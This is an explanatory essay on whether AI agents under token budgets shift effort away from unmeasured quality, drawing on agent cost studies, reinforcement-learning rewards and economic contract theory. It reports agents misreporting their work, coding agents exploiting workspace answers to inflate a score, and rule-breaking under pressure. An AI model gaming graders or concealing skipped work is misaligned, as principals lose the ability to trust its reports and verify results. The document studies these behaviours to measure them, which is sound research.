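# Do AI agents on a fixed budget neglect the parts of their work that nobody measures?

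## Agents, budgets and the work that checks miss

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a command line or a browser. Organisations use agents to repair software, search documents and write reports, and they usually limit an agent's budget for each task. They also tend to check the results automatically, because reading everything an agent produces would use up much of the time it saved. These checks cover only part of what makes the work good, so an agent short of budget might put less effort into the rest and hand in the result as if nothing were missing.

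### A bug to fix

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that sometimes makes the checkout page charge a customer twice. Economists call the shop the *principal*, meaning the person or organisation the agent works for. Besides the fix, the shop wants new tests that would catch the bug if it came back, an updated page of documentation, code that opens no security hole, and an accurate report of what the agent did and did not do. The only check on the result is a suite of automated tests that a programmer wrote beforehand, which runs on the finished code and returns a pass or a fail.

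*Measured quality* means the aspects of the work that this check picks up, which here are that the page charges once and that whatever worked before still works. *Unmeasured quality* means the aspects that the principal cares about but the check misses, which here are the agent's own tests, the documentation, most of the security and the report. The line between them depends on the check, so if the shop adds a security scanner, part of security becomes measured. Unmeasured quality can still be measurable, since a programmer could read the documentation in five minutes. Economists reserve the term "non-contractible" for quality that nobody can specify or prove well enough for payment to depend on it. The two kinds also overlap somewhat, because an agent that writes its own test for the double charge is more likely to get the repair right.

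### What the agent spends tokens on

The agent works in rounds. In each round the model reads the text so far, reasons about it and asks for a tool, for instance to open the checkout file or run a command. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the next round starts from that longer text. The Cursor Research Team (2026), in its *Composer 2 Technical Report*, puts this formally. Given a task $x$, the model draws each action $a_i$ from a probability distribution

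$$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid x, h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the history up to that point: all the earlier actions and what the tools returned. The outcome of the whole run, or *rollout*, is the final state of the agent's working environment, which in the shop's case means the files as the agent leaves them.

A *token* is the unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, that providers use to count and bill a model's reading and writing. Reading accounts for most of the bill because the model rereads the whole history in every round. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, calls the result a "context snowball". The phrase is based on research by Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), who ran eight models on 500 real software issues, four times each, in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*. Agentic coding took on the order of a thousand times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code,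 and most of them were input. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, found a similar pattern in the bills of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where storing and re-reading earlier text made up about 87% of the cost they could reconstruct. Under the prices they worked with, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each re-reading costs a tenth of that normal price. So when the agent runs the shop's tests early on, the output adds to the bill once when it is stored and a little more in every later round.

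Bai and colleagues sorted the rounds by purpose for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Setting up took 10% of them, exploring the code 30%, making the fix 34%, validating it 17%, and closing out (final checks, cleaning up, the summary) 10%. Roughly a quarter of the rounds go to checking and finishing, and these mostly come late. In the single run that the researchers traced step by step, cost jumped when the agent ran tests or wrote its final summary, as well as when it explored the repository or created files. An agent could save some of its budget by skipping some of the checking and finishing, and a grader that only runs tests on the finished code would miss many of these cuts unless they made the fix worse.

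Agents are also poor at predicting how many tokens they will need. Total token use differed by up to 30 times between runs on the same task. When the researchers asked the models to predict their own use beforehand, the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model guessed too low. An agent that plans to write the documentation last may therefore have fewer tokens left for it than expected.

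### Kinds of limit

A *budget* is a limit on the tokens, time, steps or money that an agent may spend on one task. Budgets differ in whether reaching the limit ends the run and whether the agent can see the limit. Two other controls, the effort setting and the context window, also affect spending but aren't budgets in this sense.

| Limit | What it bounds | Does it end the run? | Can the agent see it? |
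|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced token cap | Tokens over the whole task | Yes | Only if the prompt mentions it |
| Advisory budget | Tokens over the whole task | No | Yes, often as a countdown |
| Effort setting | How much the model thinks and checks at each step | No | It influences the model but gives no count of what is left |
| Context window | Text the model can hold in view at once | Yes, unless software shortens the history | Some models receive a running count |
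| Step limit | Number of rounds | Yes | Only if the prompt mentions it |
| Clock time | Minutes or hours | Yes, where someone enforces it | If the prompt mentions it; a tool can show the time but not the limit |
| Money | Estimated spending | Yes, sometimes with an overshoot | Only if the prompt mentions it |

An *enforced cap* ends the run when the agent has used it up, whether or not the agent knew about it. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of enforcement and knowledge separately in an experiment on program repair. Some agents worked under a silent cap, others worked under the same cap with one added sentence that gave its size, and a further group got the sentence without the cap. Before each call to the model, the controlling software added up the tokens already spent, the tokens in the next input and a reserve of 512 tokens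 for the answer, and ended the run if the sum exceeded the cap. Enforcement lowered the share of programs repaired, and telling the agent about the cap did not help.

An *advisory budget* is a limit that the agent is supposed to keep to but that is not enforced. Anthropic's *Task budgets* documentation describes one for its Claude models. The model sees a running countdown of the tokens left and uses it to set priorities and finish in an orderly way, but it may exceed the budget if it is in the middle of something. A separate setting cuts off any single response that gets too long.

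Two token budgets of the same size can differ a lot in how tight they are, depending on what counts against them. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens audits some code for security problems in three requests. Each request re-sends the full history, but the countdown subtracts only the new tokens, which come to 5,000, 6,800 and 7,200, or 19,000 in total. Nabi and colleagues counted the full context at every call. The same three requests would use about 35,800 tokens by their method, and the gap would widen with every further request.

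The *effort setting* controls how much the model thinks and checks at each step. Anthropic's *Effort* documentation describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", with five levels. At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls and confirm briefly that it has finished. At higher levels, it may add detailed summaries of its changes and fuller code comments. The documentation warns that in long agent prompts, the lowest level makes Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check. A beginner's guide from Anthropic also lists planning, re-reading and verifying among the things the model drops when effort is lowered.

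That is nearly a list of what the shop's test suite would miss. But it only describes an agent doing less in general, which is different from protecting the graded work at the expense of the rest. It also doesn't hold for every model. Anthropic says that effort barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies.

The *context window* is the amount of text a model can process at once, up to a million tokens for the larger models, according to Anthropic's *Context windows* documentation. Software can make room by replacing earlier history with a summary. The window can look like a budget to the agent, although nobody sets it for a particular job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a few other models receive the window's size at the start and an update on the remaining room after each tool call.

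Limits on money and steps are usually enforced outside the model. Anthropic's *CLI reference* for Claude Code lists one option that stops a run once estimated spending reaches a set dollar amount (actual spending can exceed it) and another that caps the number of turns. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also gets instructions for what to do when it reaches its budget. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* says the agent should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and whatever blocked it, and suggest what to do next. Running out of budget does not count as finishing the job. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, writes that the feature seems to work mainly through prompts that the software inserts at the end of a turn. The shop's agent would then get an explicit request for an honest account of its work when some of it is unfinished.

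Whether an agent can see its budget affects what a principal can conclude from missing work. If the shop's agent has a cap it can't see and hits it before reaching the documentation, the documentation is missing because it came last. The agent didn't know its budget was running out, so it couldn't have skipped the documentation to save budget.

### What training rewards

Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*: the agent attempts practice tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that the kinds of attempt that scored well become more likely. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the standard recipe for software. The grader runs a set of hidden tests on the code in its final state $s$ and computes

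$$R(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} o_t(s),$$

where $m$ is the number of tests and $o_t(s)$ is 1 if test $t$ passes and 0 if it fails. The product is 1 only when every test passes. A few of the tests fail on the original code and should pass after the repair ("fail-to-pass"). Most of them pass already and guard against damage to existing functions ("pass-to-pass"). *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training models, includes a stage of exactly this kind on about 4,000 tasks: 1.0 if all the tests pass, 0.0 otherwise, with no reward for intermediate steps and no second model to judge the work.

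The algorithm learns by comparing the scores of several attempts at the same task. In one common version, the credit for each attempt is its own reward minus the average reward of the others. Suppose the agent tries to fix the checkout bug eight times and passes twice. Each success gets $1 - 1/7 \approx 0.86$ and each failure gets $0 - 2/7 \approx -0.29$. In the plain form of the method, every token of an attempt gets that same credit. If the agent also updates the documentation and admits that it never tested refunds in one successful attempt, but does neither in the other, both attempts still get 0.86 because the reward depends only on passing.

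Indifference alone doesn't teach an agent to neglect documentation. A charge for effort could. The Cursor Research Team subtracts a length penalty from the reward,

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $x$ is a weighted sum of the tokens the agent spends on thinking, tools and its final message, together with its numbers of tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. The slope of this curve is $(1+kx)^{-q}$, which falls as $x$ grows, so an extra paragraph costs most in a short run. With passing tests and this penalty as the only terms, the attempt that skipped the documentation would come out ahead, and training would favour it.

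Cursor's actual reward has more terms than that. It covers succinctness and good engineering practice as well as correctness, with further rewards for coding style and communication and a penalty for leaving to-do items unfinished. How training affects an agent's handling of unmeasured work therefore depends a good deal on the developer. Many developers still rely on tests because, as *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) explains, tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, though they "cover only a thin layer of intent". Tests also grade only the final state of the code, so they don't check whether the agent's message to its principal is true. The Qwen Team also bases rewards on written scoring guides and users' reactions, which can assess more than tests do.

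How a grader weights the things it does measure also matters. Xu and colleagues rewarded an agent for the fraction of tests it passed, instead of only for passing them all, and its performance collapsed during training. One problem they point to is that pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing code still works, usually far outnumber the tests that check the repair. An agent can therefore lose more reward by breaking existing code than it gains by making progress on the repair, which discourages it from changing anything.

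### The claim in four steps

The worry about agents on a fixed budget is really four claims in a row:

1. Some of the quality that the principal wants goes unmeasured.
2. The agent's effort follows measurement, so the unmeasured part gets less than the principal would choose.
3. A tighter budget moves effort further in that direction.
4. The agent does not report the move.

The first of the four claims is the safest. It is true of the shop almost by definition, and would be false only if the shop cared about nothing beyond the tests or had a much broader check. The claim about effort is less certain. Training on tests could make it true, but the agent may write the documentation simply because the shop asked, and it may not know which parts of its work anyone will grade.

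Even if agents put more effort into the work that is measured, the budget may not be the reason. An agent might ignore the documentation however many tokens it had, so a tighter limit couldn't reduce that effort further. With a tighter limit, it might also cut back evenly on everything, or write careful documentation and run out of tokens before finishing the repair. To show that tight budgets lead agents to neglect unmeasured work, a study has to compare how they divide their effort under loose and tight limits. Showing that tight limits make the work worse overall isn't enough.

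The claim that agents don't report the work they skip is also separate from the others. The shop's agent might drop the documentation but say so in the first line of its report, and the shop could then decide whether to pay for another run. Or an agent with plenty of budget left might describe tests it never ran. The shop is worst off when all four claims hold, because it then has a passing grade, a report that mentions no problems and no reason to look further.

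## Running out, setting priorities, shifting effort and hiding it

Suppose the online shop halves its agent's budget, and the next few fixes come back with little or no documentation. The agent may have run out of budget before writing it, or all of the agent's work may have got worse. The agent may also have dropped the documentation because the shop needs it least, or because nobody grades it. In any of these cases, the agent's report may or may not mention the gap. The cases can look identical on a single fix, but the shop would want to respond to them differently, because a higher cap helps in some and a broader check helps in others.

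### Definitions

A *cut-off* happens when a limit ends the run while the agent is still working, so some work is missing only because it came late. The run's log shows whether the limit or the agent ended the run. An agent that was cut off should go on to the documentation if the shop lets it resume with extra tokens. Even when the log shows a cut-off, though, an agent that can see its budget may have put the documentation last because nobody grades it.

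In an *even decline*, every part of the work loses about the same share of its quality. For example, an agent that thinks less at each step might produce more failed repairs, weaker tests and vaguer documentation.

*Triage* means dropping what matters least to the principal when the agent can't do everything. To make this exact, one needs to know how the principal would have spent the budget. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, define that ideal as the solution to

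$$\max_{e_1,\dots,e_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, g_i(e_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\le B,$$

where $e_i$ is the effort spent on part $i$ of the work, $g_i(e_i)$ is the quality which that effort buys, $w_i$ is how much the principal cares about it, and $B$ is the budget. An agent that triages moves to the principal's best split for the smaller $B$. That split can be very lopsided. If the repair takes 40,000 tokens and is worthless when half done, and the documentation takes another 10,000, then a budget of 80,000 covers both. With 40,000, the shop itself would spend everything on the repair. The documentation would disappear even if grading had no influence on the agent at all.

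*Substitution* means moving effort from unmeasured to measured quality because only measured quality is rewarded. An agent is substituting only if, with the same budget and the same principal, it would have put more effort into the documentation had it expected someone to grade it. In Wang and Huang's model, the agent acts as if an unmeasured part were worth only $(1-\lambda)w_i$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and represents how strongly evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. They propose estimating $\lambda$ by comparing what the agent does with and without evaluation.

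*Concealment* occurs when an agent's report omits or misstates a shortfall that the agent's own history shows. It can accompany any of the other four, and the quality of the work doesn't reveal it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent can report unfinished work accurately and successful work inaccurately.

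### Borderline cases

If the agent skips the documentation and admits this in its report, it has hidden nothing. The admission doesn't show why it skipped the work, though, since an agent that neglects ungraded work could also be open about doing so.

Skipping the documentation is triage if the shop would have agreed to it, given the budget and the facts the agent had at the time. A shop whose support staff use the page to handle refunds might prefer a slightly less polished repair and an updated page. Researchers should ask for the principal's priorities before the runs, because someone who sees a working repair first may approve of whatever the agent sacrificed for it. Agreement about the work doesn't excuse a false report. If the agent skips the page but says it updated it, it has triaged and concealed the fact.

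An agent that writes the documentation only when it expects a grade looks like a plain case of substitution. But it may be trying to triage, having wrongly guessed from the lack of a grade that the shop doesn't care about documentation.

The agent may also wrongly believe that it did the work. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues analysed, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a contributor's separate copy. The report misled the user, but the agent hadn't saved any effort, and nothing suggests that it knew the report was wrong. An agent's own checks can also miss mistakes like this. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on its highest effort setting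 that built a simulator of a word game. The agent's internal check passed, but almost all of the simulated games broke the rules.

Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 sampled work reports. They compared claims with the records of the work and did not try to establish intent, so this figure mixes concealment with honest error. The agent's history helps to distinguish the two. If the report says that the agent updated the documentation, but the history contains no attempt to edit it, the agent had the information to report correctly, though it could have lost track of a long history.

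### Broken rules and cheated checks

Substitution is also different from breaking an explicit rule. Suppose the shop requires the agent to run the full test suite before finishing, and the agent skips it because it is low on tokens. One log is enough to establish the breach, whereas detecting substitution usually requires comparing runs. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, study this kind of rule-breaking, including cases where the agent cannot reach its goal without breaking a rule. The two can overlap. If the shop also required the agent to update the documentation before finishing, skipping that would break a rule whatever the reason.

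Exploiting a faulty grader is different again, because it makes the measured score misleading. The shop's agent might write code that recognises the test for the double charge and returns the expected answer, while real customers still pay twice. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a public score to improve. The score was calculated from a file whose correct answers were in the workspace. In the first task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited those answers within ten rounds of requests for a better score. Such shortcuts raise the public score without improving results on a hidden evaluation. Under substitution, the repair works and would pass a fresh set of tests, but other parts of the work suffer. Wang and Huang use "reward hacking" for both exploiting a grader and merely shifting effort.

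### What the scores can show

Researchers could run the shop's agent on many similar bugs, with the full budget and with half of it. They would record the test score and have reviewers grade the documentation without knowing which budget the agent had. Each cell in the table gives the test score and then the documentation score, both out of 100. All the numbers are invented.

| What the agent does | Full budget | Half budget | Half budget, agent expects a documentation grade |
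|---|---|---|---|
| Declines evenly | 80, 70 | 60, 52 | 60, 53 |
| Hits the cap before the documentation | 80, 70 | 78, 35 | 78, 36 |
| Triages | 80, 70 | 78, 35 | 78, 36 |
| Substitutes | 80, 70 | 78, 35 | 69, 61 |

An even decline is fairly easy to recognise because both scores fall by about a quarter. A drop in documentation from 70 to 35 while the test score barely moves is the pattern expected from substitution, but triage and cut-offs can produce the same averages. Most cut-offs show up in the logs. The spread of scores can also reveal them, because an average of 35 may come from complete documentation in half the runs and none in the other half. Neither the logs nor the spread helps much to distinguish triage from substitution, since the agent chooses to stop in both cases.

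The meaning of "even" is also unclear when the scales differ. A documentation score of 52 has no natural equivalent among test scores, and an easy bug might leave the test score near 100 whatever the agent does. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the agent updated the page at all, researchers can compare odds instead of percentages. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this because a rate that starts near 0 or 100% has little room to move. A fall from 98% to 96% roughly halves the odds, as does a fall from 67% to 50%.

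### Changing what the agent expects

The last column of the table shows the condition that distinguishes triage from substitution. The researchers tell the agent that reviewers will grade the documentation, but don't change the budget or what the shop wants. An agent that was triaging has no reason to change its split, while one that was substituting moves effort back to the documentation. Its test score should then fall, because it has fewer tokens left for the work the tests measure. If the documentation improves and nothing else gets worse, the agent probably had tokens to spare.

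To find out whether the tight budget is responsible, the researchers also need to give the message to agents with the full budget. Let $D$ be the average documentation score in each condition. The quantity of interest is

$$S = \big[D_{\text{half, graded}} - D_{\text{half, ungraded}}\big] - \big[D_{\text{full, graded}} - D_{\text{full, ungraded}}\big].$$

If the message raises documentation from 35 to 61 on half the budget and from 70 to 72 on the full one (still invented numbers), then $S = 26 - 2 = 24$ points. For another agent, the message might raise it from 30 to 58 on half the budget and from 45 to 72 on the full one, so $S = 28 - 27 = 1$. That agent substitutes heavily on either budget, and the tight budget explains almost none of it. The full design therefore varies both the budget and the expected grading, and scores both kinds of quality in every run. Because $S$ combines four noisy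 averages instead of two, measuring it as precisely as a simple difference takes about twice as many runs per condition.

The message has to be worded carefully, because an agent that hears about a documentation grade may reasonably infer that the shop wants good documentation. Even an agent that only serves the shop would then shift its effort. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*, and it spoiled their early experiments. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from invented documents that EU law favored a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership agreed and adopted it.

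Their solution was to make the grader's preferences conflict with the users'. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies write what the grader likes, they can't be doing it for the users. In the shop's case, one version of the task would tell the agent that the shop can do without documentation this time but reviewers will grade it. The other would tell it that the shop badly needs documentation but nobody will grade it. An agent that serves the shop should write more documentation in the second version, and one that serves the grader should do the opposite. An experiment without this swap should at least state the shop's priorities in the same words in every condition.

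If all this is in the prompt, a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test. Højmark and colleagues show a model siding with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that. They trained the beliefs into the models partly for this reason. But the training could change a model in other ways, and the models didn't always recall the new beliefs in more complex tasks, which is worrying for an agent that works through a whole code repository. If prompting and training gave the same result, I'd treat that as much better evidence than a result from either alone.

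In the capped-repair experiment by Nabi and colleagues, even an irrelevant sentence raised the share of programs repaired by 7.2 percentage points. Agents that don't get the message about grading should therefore get an unrelated sentence of similar length. The sentence Nabi and colleagues used wouldn't work here because it described the task as part of a batch of automated evaluations, which hinted at grading.

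### Why simpler studies fall short

In the substitution row, the test score falls from 80 to 78, so researchers who recorded only that score might conclude that half the budget is nearly as good as the full budget. Nabi and colleagues' experiment has this limitation. It varies both the budget and what the agent knows about it, but its outcome measure is whether the program passes its tests.

Even when a study varies only the budget and records both scores, the budget might not constrain the agent. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, a 2025 paper, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, averaged 13.8 searches with a budget of 30 tool calls and 14.2 with a budget of 100. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research runs that both ended with less than half of the money for model calls spent. One agent declared its project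 complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. A limit that the agents never came close to reaching can't easily explain what was missing from their work. Researchers should first measure how much the agent uses without a limit, then set the tight budget well below that.

Whether a longer budget helps or hurts also depends on what the agent knows. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had to estimate redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects in space. They were scored by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. Without extra information, a longer budget lowered the mean score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because agents pursued a wrong approach further. When agents were given a description of the interface they had to work with,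 a longer budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38.

Reviewers who score the documentation need a scoring guide that the agent can't see. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, copies its guide into the agent's environment only after the agent has finished, and it uses test output as evidence for the grader instead of as the score. Automated reviewers may be good enough. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), raising the effort setting of the model that wrote the answers increased their average score from 0.79 to 0.93 out of 1, but raising it for the same model as judge changed the average verdict by only 0.001. The low-effort judge was less consistent when it graded the same answer again, so a study that uses one needs more gradings. The agents' effort setting has to stay fixed across conditions, or its effect can't be separated from the budget's.

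The experiment by He and colleagues comes closest to the full design. They had Codex and Claude Code build models of how people play a word game, at three effort settings, and told each agent which of two metrics to optimise. They then calculated both metrics for every run. On all four metrics (two for each of two tasks), agents did better when told to optimise that metric than when the researchers only recorded it. So an agent's assigned target affects where its effort goes. But naming a metric also tells the agent what its principal wants, so obedience explains the result as well as substitution does. The study also varied effort settings instead of budgets, and it ran each of its 144 configurations only once.

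## Economic models of quality that a contract cannot specify

Long before AI agents existed, economists argued that people put more effort into work that is measured, using schoolteachers, builders and private prisons as examples. They have two main models. In one, a worker divides effort between a task that pays and a task that doesn't, and quality can suffer on the unpaid task because effort goes to the paid one. In the other, a contractor gets a fixed price and keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it can profit by cutting quality that the contract doesn't specify.

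### What makes quality non-contractible

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the usual reasons why payment can't be made to depend on some kinds of quality. The parties may be unable to observe the quality, or both may observe it but be unable to prove it to a court at a reasonable cost. It may also be impossible to describe unambiguously. For instance, a homeowner and a builder can agree that the builder was careless about details and still have nothing that a judge could check against the contract.

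Contracts also leave out things that the parties could have included, because nobody thinks of every contingency, drafting takes time, and people often expect to renegotiate later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which looks complete but doesn't cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop. Law and custom fill many of these gaps. The online shop's documentation is an omission of this kind, because the shop could have arranged for someone to check it.

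### One worker, two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test, and said a fixed wage would be better. The opponents' position makes little sense in standard models with a single task, where a good measure of performance should always be worth using, but it can make sense when there is a second task.

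Let $t_1$ be the teacher's effort on basic skills and $t_2$ the effort on higher-order thinking. The school gets a benefit $B(t_1,t_2)$, and the effort costs the teacher $C(t_1,t_2)$. Only basic skills show up in the test result, $x = t_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The school pays $\alpha x + \beta$, so $\alpha$ is the strength of the incentive and $\beta$ is the fixed part of the wage. For a teacher who dislikes risk to a degree $r$, this arrangement is worth the same as a certain payment of

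$$\alpha t_1 + \beta - C(t_1,t_2) - \tfrac{1}{2} r\alpha^2\sigma^2 .$$

The last term is there because noise in the test makes the teacher's income uncertain. The fixed part $\beta$ only moves money between the two sides, so the best contract maximises the joint surplus, $B - C - \tfrac{1}{2}r\alpha^2\sigma^2$, given how the teacher will respond to $\alpha$.

The teacher raises each kind of effort until a little more of it costs as much as it pays. With subscripts for derivatives, that means

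$$C_1 = \alpha, \qquad C_2 = 0 .$$

The second condition doesn't imply that the teacher ignores higher-order thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly, and only need paying to go beyond that. But the amount they do willingly depends on what else they are doing. Differentiating $C_2 = 0$ gives

$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

where $C_{12}$ is how much extra work on basic skills raises the cost of a further hour on thinking. If $C_{12}$ is positive, for example because the teacher gets tired, every increase in $t_1$ lowers $t_2$. The best incentive takes account of this loss:

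$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)} .$$

The numerator is the value of a little more basic-skills teaching minus the value of the other teaching it displaces. The denominator grows with noise and with the teacher's dislike of risk, both of which are reasons to tie less of the teacher's pay to results.

Some invented numbers show how much the displaced work matters. Suppose the test is perfectly accurate ($\sigma^2 = 0$), $C_{11} = C_{22} = 1$, and a unit of basic-skills effort is worth 1 to the school. If $C_{12} = 0.5$, each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces half a unit on thinking. When thinking is also worth 1 per unit, the best $\alpha$ is 0.5. When it is worth 2, the best $\alpha$ is zero, even though the test is perfectly accurate and basic skills are valuable. When it is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, so the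 school would want to pay less for better results. If teachers could lower the scores without any effort, that wouldn't work, and the school would offer no incentive.

The result reverses when work on one task makes the other easier, as when preparing a lesson on basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning. $C_{12}$ is then negative, and rewarding the measured task also increases effort on the unmeasured one. With $C_{12} = -0.5$ and both kinds of effort worth 1, the best $\alpha$ is 1.5, compared with 1 if the tasks were unrelated. Predicting whether a test will harm the work it leaves out therefore requires knowing how the tasks interact.

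Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case, in which the worker cares only about total effort and not how it is divided between tasks. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder to remodel a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Suppose the builder is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed fee. The builder will then divide those hours as the homeowner wishes, say 30 on careful work and 10 on keeping to the schedule. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the builder will spend all of the time on punctuality. A fixed fee is therefore best even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

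That prediction is extreme because the builder has no pride in the work and no reputation to protect. But it may explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include incentives to finish on time, which had puzzled economists. Such incentives are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can check its quality. (Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention another explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would make a deadline meaningless.) They see a similar pattern in fast food. The owner of a franchised restaurant pays at most 10% of sales in royalties and keeps the rest, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit incentive. Unlike the manager, the owner bears the cost of letting the restaurant run down.

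Besides keeping incentives weak, an employer in the model can remedy neglect by restricting the activities that compete for a worker's attention, or by splitting up the job so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The first person can then have strong incentives without neglecting anything.

### Measures that reward the wrong effort

Unlike the teacher's test, which measures only one of the two tasks, some measures respond to everything a worker does but give it the wrong weights. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that base the agent's pay on something other than the principal's actual objective. It shows that such contracts generally fail to produce the ideal effort even when the agent doesn't mind risk, so the problem isn't just noise.

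A simple version of this involves a support worker who earns a rate $b$ for each unit of a performance measure, such as tickets closed. The worker sees each ticket before deciding how hard to work on it. A unit of effort adds $v$ to the firm's value and $p$ to the measure, and effort $e$ costs the worker $e^2/2$. The worker therefore chooses $e = bp$, and the rate that leaves the largest surplus is

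$$b^* = \frac{E[vp]}{E[p^2]},$$

where $E$ stands for the average over tickets.

Suppose half the tickets are difficult, with $v = 1.5$ and $p = 0.5$, and half are easy, with $v = 0.5$ and $p = 1.5$. At a rate of 1, the worker puts three times as much effort into the easy tickets as into the difficult ones, when the firm wants the opposite. A manager who looked only at averages would miss this, because a unit of effort adds an average of 1 to both value and the measure. The surplus at this rate is 0.125 per ticket, compared with an ideal of 0.625. Cutting the rate to the optimum, 0.6, raises the surplus to 0.225, but most of the potential surplus is still lost because the worker still favours the easy tickets.

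*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two properties, its distortion and its risk. In this example, the support worker's measure has a lot of distortion and no risk.

### A contractor who keeps the savings

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private contractor. Its main application is prisons. The contract sets a price and describes a basic service, but it can't cover everything, so the contractor can find ways to save money without breaching it, such as hiring cheaper guards. Both sides can see that quality has fallen, but neither can prove it in court.

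The manager of the prison puts effort $e$ into cutting costs and effort $i$ into improving quality. Cost cutting saves $c(e)$ but lowers quality by $b(e)$, while the other kind of effort raises quality by $\beta(i)$, net of what the improvement costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1. The socially ideal levels, $e^*$ and $i^*$, satisfy

$$c'(e^*) - b'(e^*) = 1, \qquad \beta'(i^*) = 1 .$$

That is, the manager should keep looking for savings until one more unit of effort brings in only 1, after subtracting the harm to quality. A private contractor chooses $e_M$ and $i_M$ so that

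$$c'(e_M) = 1, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\beta'(i_M) = 1 .$$

The harm $b'$ no longer appears, because the contractor keeps the saving and the government bears the loss of quality. The contractor therefore cuts costs too far. It also does too little to improve quality. It is paid for an improvement that isn't in the contract only if the government agrees to a new price, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally, so the contractor gets only half.

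A public employee needs the government's permission for changes of either kind, so they bargain over the saving minus the harm. The employee's conditions are

$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left[c'(e_G) - b'(e_G)\right] = 1, \qquad \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\beta'(i_G) = 1,$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and is lower when the government could easily put someone else in the job and use the ideas anyway. The employee does take the harm into account, but has little reason to look for improvements of any sort.

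As an invented example, let $c(e) = 4\sqrt{e}$, $b(e) = e$ and $\beta(i) = 4\sqrt{i}$. The units could be millions of dollars.

| Who runs the prison | Money saved | Quality lost to cost cutting | Quality gained from improvements | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social ideal | 4.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Private contractor | 8.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Public employee, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.67 | 0.44 | 4.00 | 1.44 | 4.78 |
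| Public employee, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 0.89 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.73 |

The contractor saves twice as much as would be ideal. Its cost cutting takes 4 units of effort and does 4 units of harm to save 8, so society gains nothing from it, but the contractor gains 4. An employee who is hard to replace produces a better overall result than the contractor. An employee with very weak incentives produces a worse one, even though quality is slightly higher.

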